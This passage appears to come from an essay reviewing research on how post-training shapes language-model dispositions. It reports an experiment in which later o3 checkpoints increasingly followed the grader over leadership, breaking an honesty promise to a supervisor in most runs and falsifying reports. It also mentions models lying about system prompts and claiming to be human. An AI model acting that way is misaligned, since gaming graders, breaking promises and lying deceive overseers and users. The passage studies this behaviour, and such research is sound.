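Højmark and colleagues tested whether models learn to side with whatever scores their answers. They used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, one aimed at capabilities and without safety training. At each checkpoint, they trained pairs of copies on invented documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded double quotation marks in code and that the company's leadership wanted single ones. For the other copy, the claims were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use a feature f:

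Δ = logit R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − logit R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't)

R is the share of programs with the feature, and logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference. The experiment uses a stylistic choice, which quotation marks the model writes, to measure a disposition, namely whose preference the model follows.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, whether the documents set the grader against leadership, users or European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other, so the later checkpoints weren't simply better at absorbing invented facts. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

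The largest effect involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to complete the task. Some documents said the grader cared only about finished tasks while leadership insisted on honesty, and others said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
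|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The ratio for the late checkpoint is (0.87/0.13) / (0.09/0.91), or about 68. By that stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

This is the strongest evidence here that post-training changes dispositions, but it compares two stages of reinforcement learning and doesn't include the base model. The Persona Selection Model came out several months earlier, so the following explanation is a reconstruction of how it might apply. Human writing includes many people who try to satisfy an examiner, such as students who revise only what will be on the test, and reinforcement learning could have made the Assistant more like them. To test this, a researcher could train o3's base model on the same documents, prompt it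 to write as such a student and see whether the odds ratio came near 68. If no prompt raised the ratio that far, the disposition would look new.

A router could also produce the pattern without any character who cares about grades. The models' written reasoning counts somewhat against this, because it sometimes mentions the grader, as a person thinking about an exam might. On tests designed to reveal the tendency, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. They took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of it.

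### Predicting what people choose

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues compared base and tuned models on transcripts of psychology experiments. Their dataset contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, the participant sees strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key for a real word and another for an invented one. The model receives the transcript up to each response and is scored on the probability it gives to the key the person pressed. A single keypress has no style, so this test avoids most of the problems of comparing prose.

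Base models predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. Instruction tuning worsened predictions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training in reasoning by 0.14. These effects are small. If the scores followed normal curves, a random score from an instruction-tuned model would be worse than a random one from its base model about 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if there were no difference. But the gap has grown across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

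Overconfidence in tuned models can't be the only cause. If the only problem were that they gave too little probability to people's less common responses, their single most likely answer would still match people's responses as often as the base model's does. Binz and colleagues found that it didn't.

Persona selection explains the gap fairly well. A tuned model may partly answer as the Assistant even when the transcript belongs to someone else, as in the coin-flip test. The Assistant is knowledgeable and careful, so the gap should be large in reasoning tasks, where people rely on shortcuts and make predictable mistakes. Reasoning was one of the two areas with the largest gaps, but the other was the psychology of language, which this account doesn't obviously predict.

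Binz and colleagues also put facts about each participant, such as age and nationality, before the transcript. If the tuned models were responding as the Assistant instead of as the participant, these facts might have helped them in particular. The facts made almost no difference to either the base or the tuned models, perhaps only because they are little help in predicting how one person will respond.

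Further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Training on data from psychology experiments made one model, Centaur, better at predicting people's behavior on tasks it hadn't seen, by 0.28 standard deviations. The loss of human-likeness therefore seems to come from what developers currently train for. They could presumably train a model to respond like a typical participant as easily as like an assistant, and persona selection would apply to both.

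### When wording is also a choice

Some differences belong to both register and disposition. The "may" in "you may not recover the money" is a stance marker, and it also makes the claim weaker than "you won't recover the money". If a tuned model hedges more than its base model, it may have become more careful about what it asserts, or it may only have picked up a cautious style.

Checking whether a model's claims are correct can help show whether tuning changed more than register. Suppose a tuned model makes 100 statements about tenancy law, hedges 40 of them and gets 81 right. If 24 of the hedged statements are right (60 per cent) and 57 of the other 60 are right (95 per cent), readers can use the hedges to judge which statements to doubt. If both groups are right about 81 per cent of the time, the hedges carry no information about accuracy and are closer to a habit of style. The base model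 needs the same check in the same register, because its hedges might be rarer but more informative.

Small changes of wording can also separate an honest reply from a dishonest one. Marks and colleagues discuss a model told to keep its system prompt secret. If a user asks about the prompt's contents, the model could say that it doesn't know them or that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, and a count of refusals would include both, but only the first is a lie. The Persona Selection Model predicts that training on the lie would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

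The word "our" raises a similar problem. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Popular science writers often use "our" this way to include the reader, which Hyland would count as engagement, but taken literally it is a false claim to be human. Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer, a claim that no convention of register could excuse.

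The base model's forum reply about the rent also contains a claim of this sort: "Did the same at my last place and it was fine." Such anecdotes are part of the forum register. A tuned model that avoids inventing personal experience may leave them out even when a researcher asks for a forum reply, which would make its reply less typical of the register. The researcher then can't hold the register completely constant, because the model's tendency to avoid such claims also changes the register.
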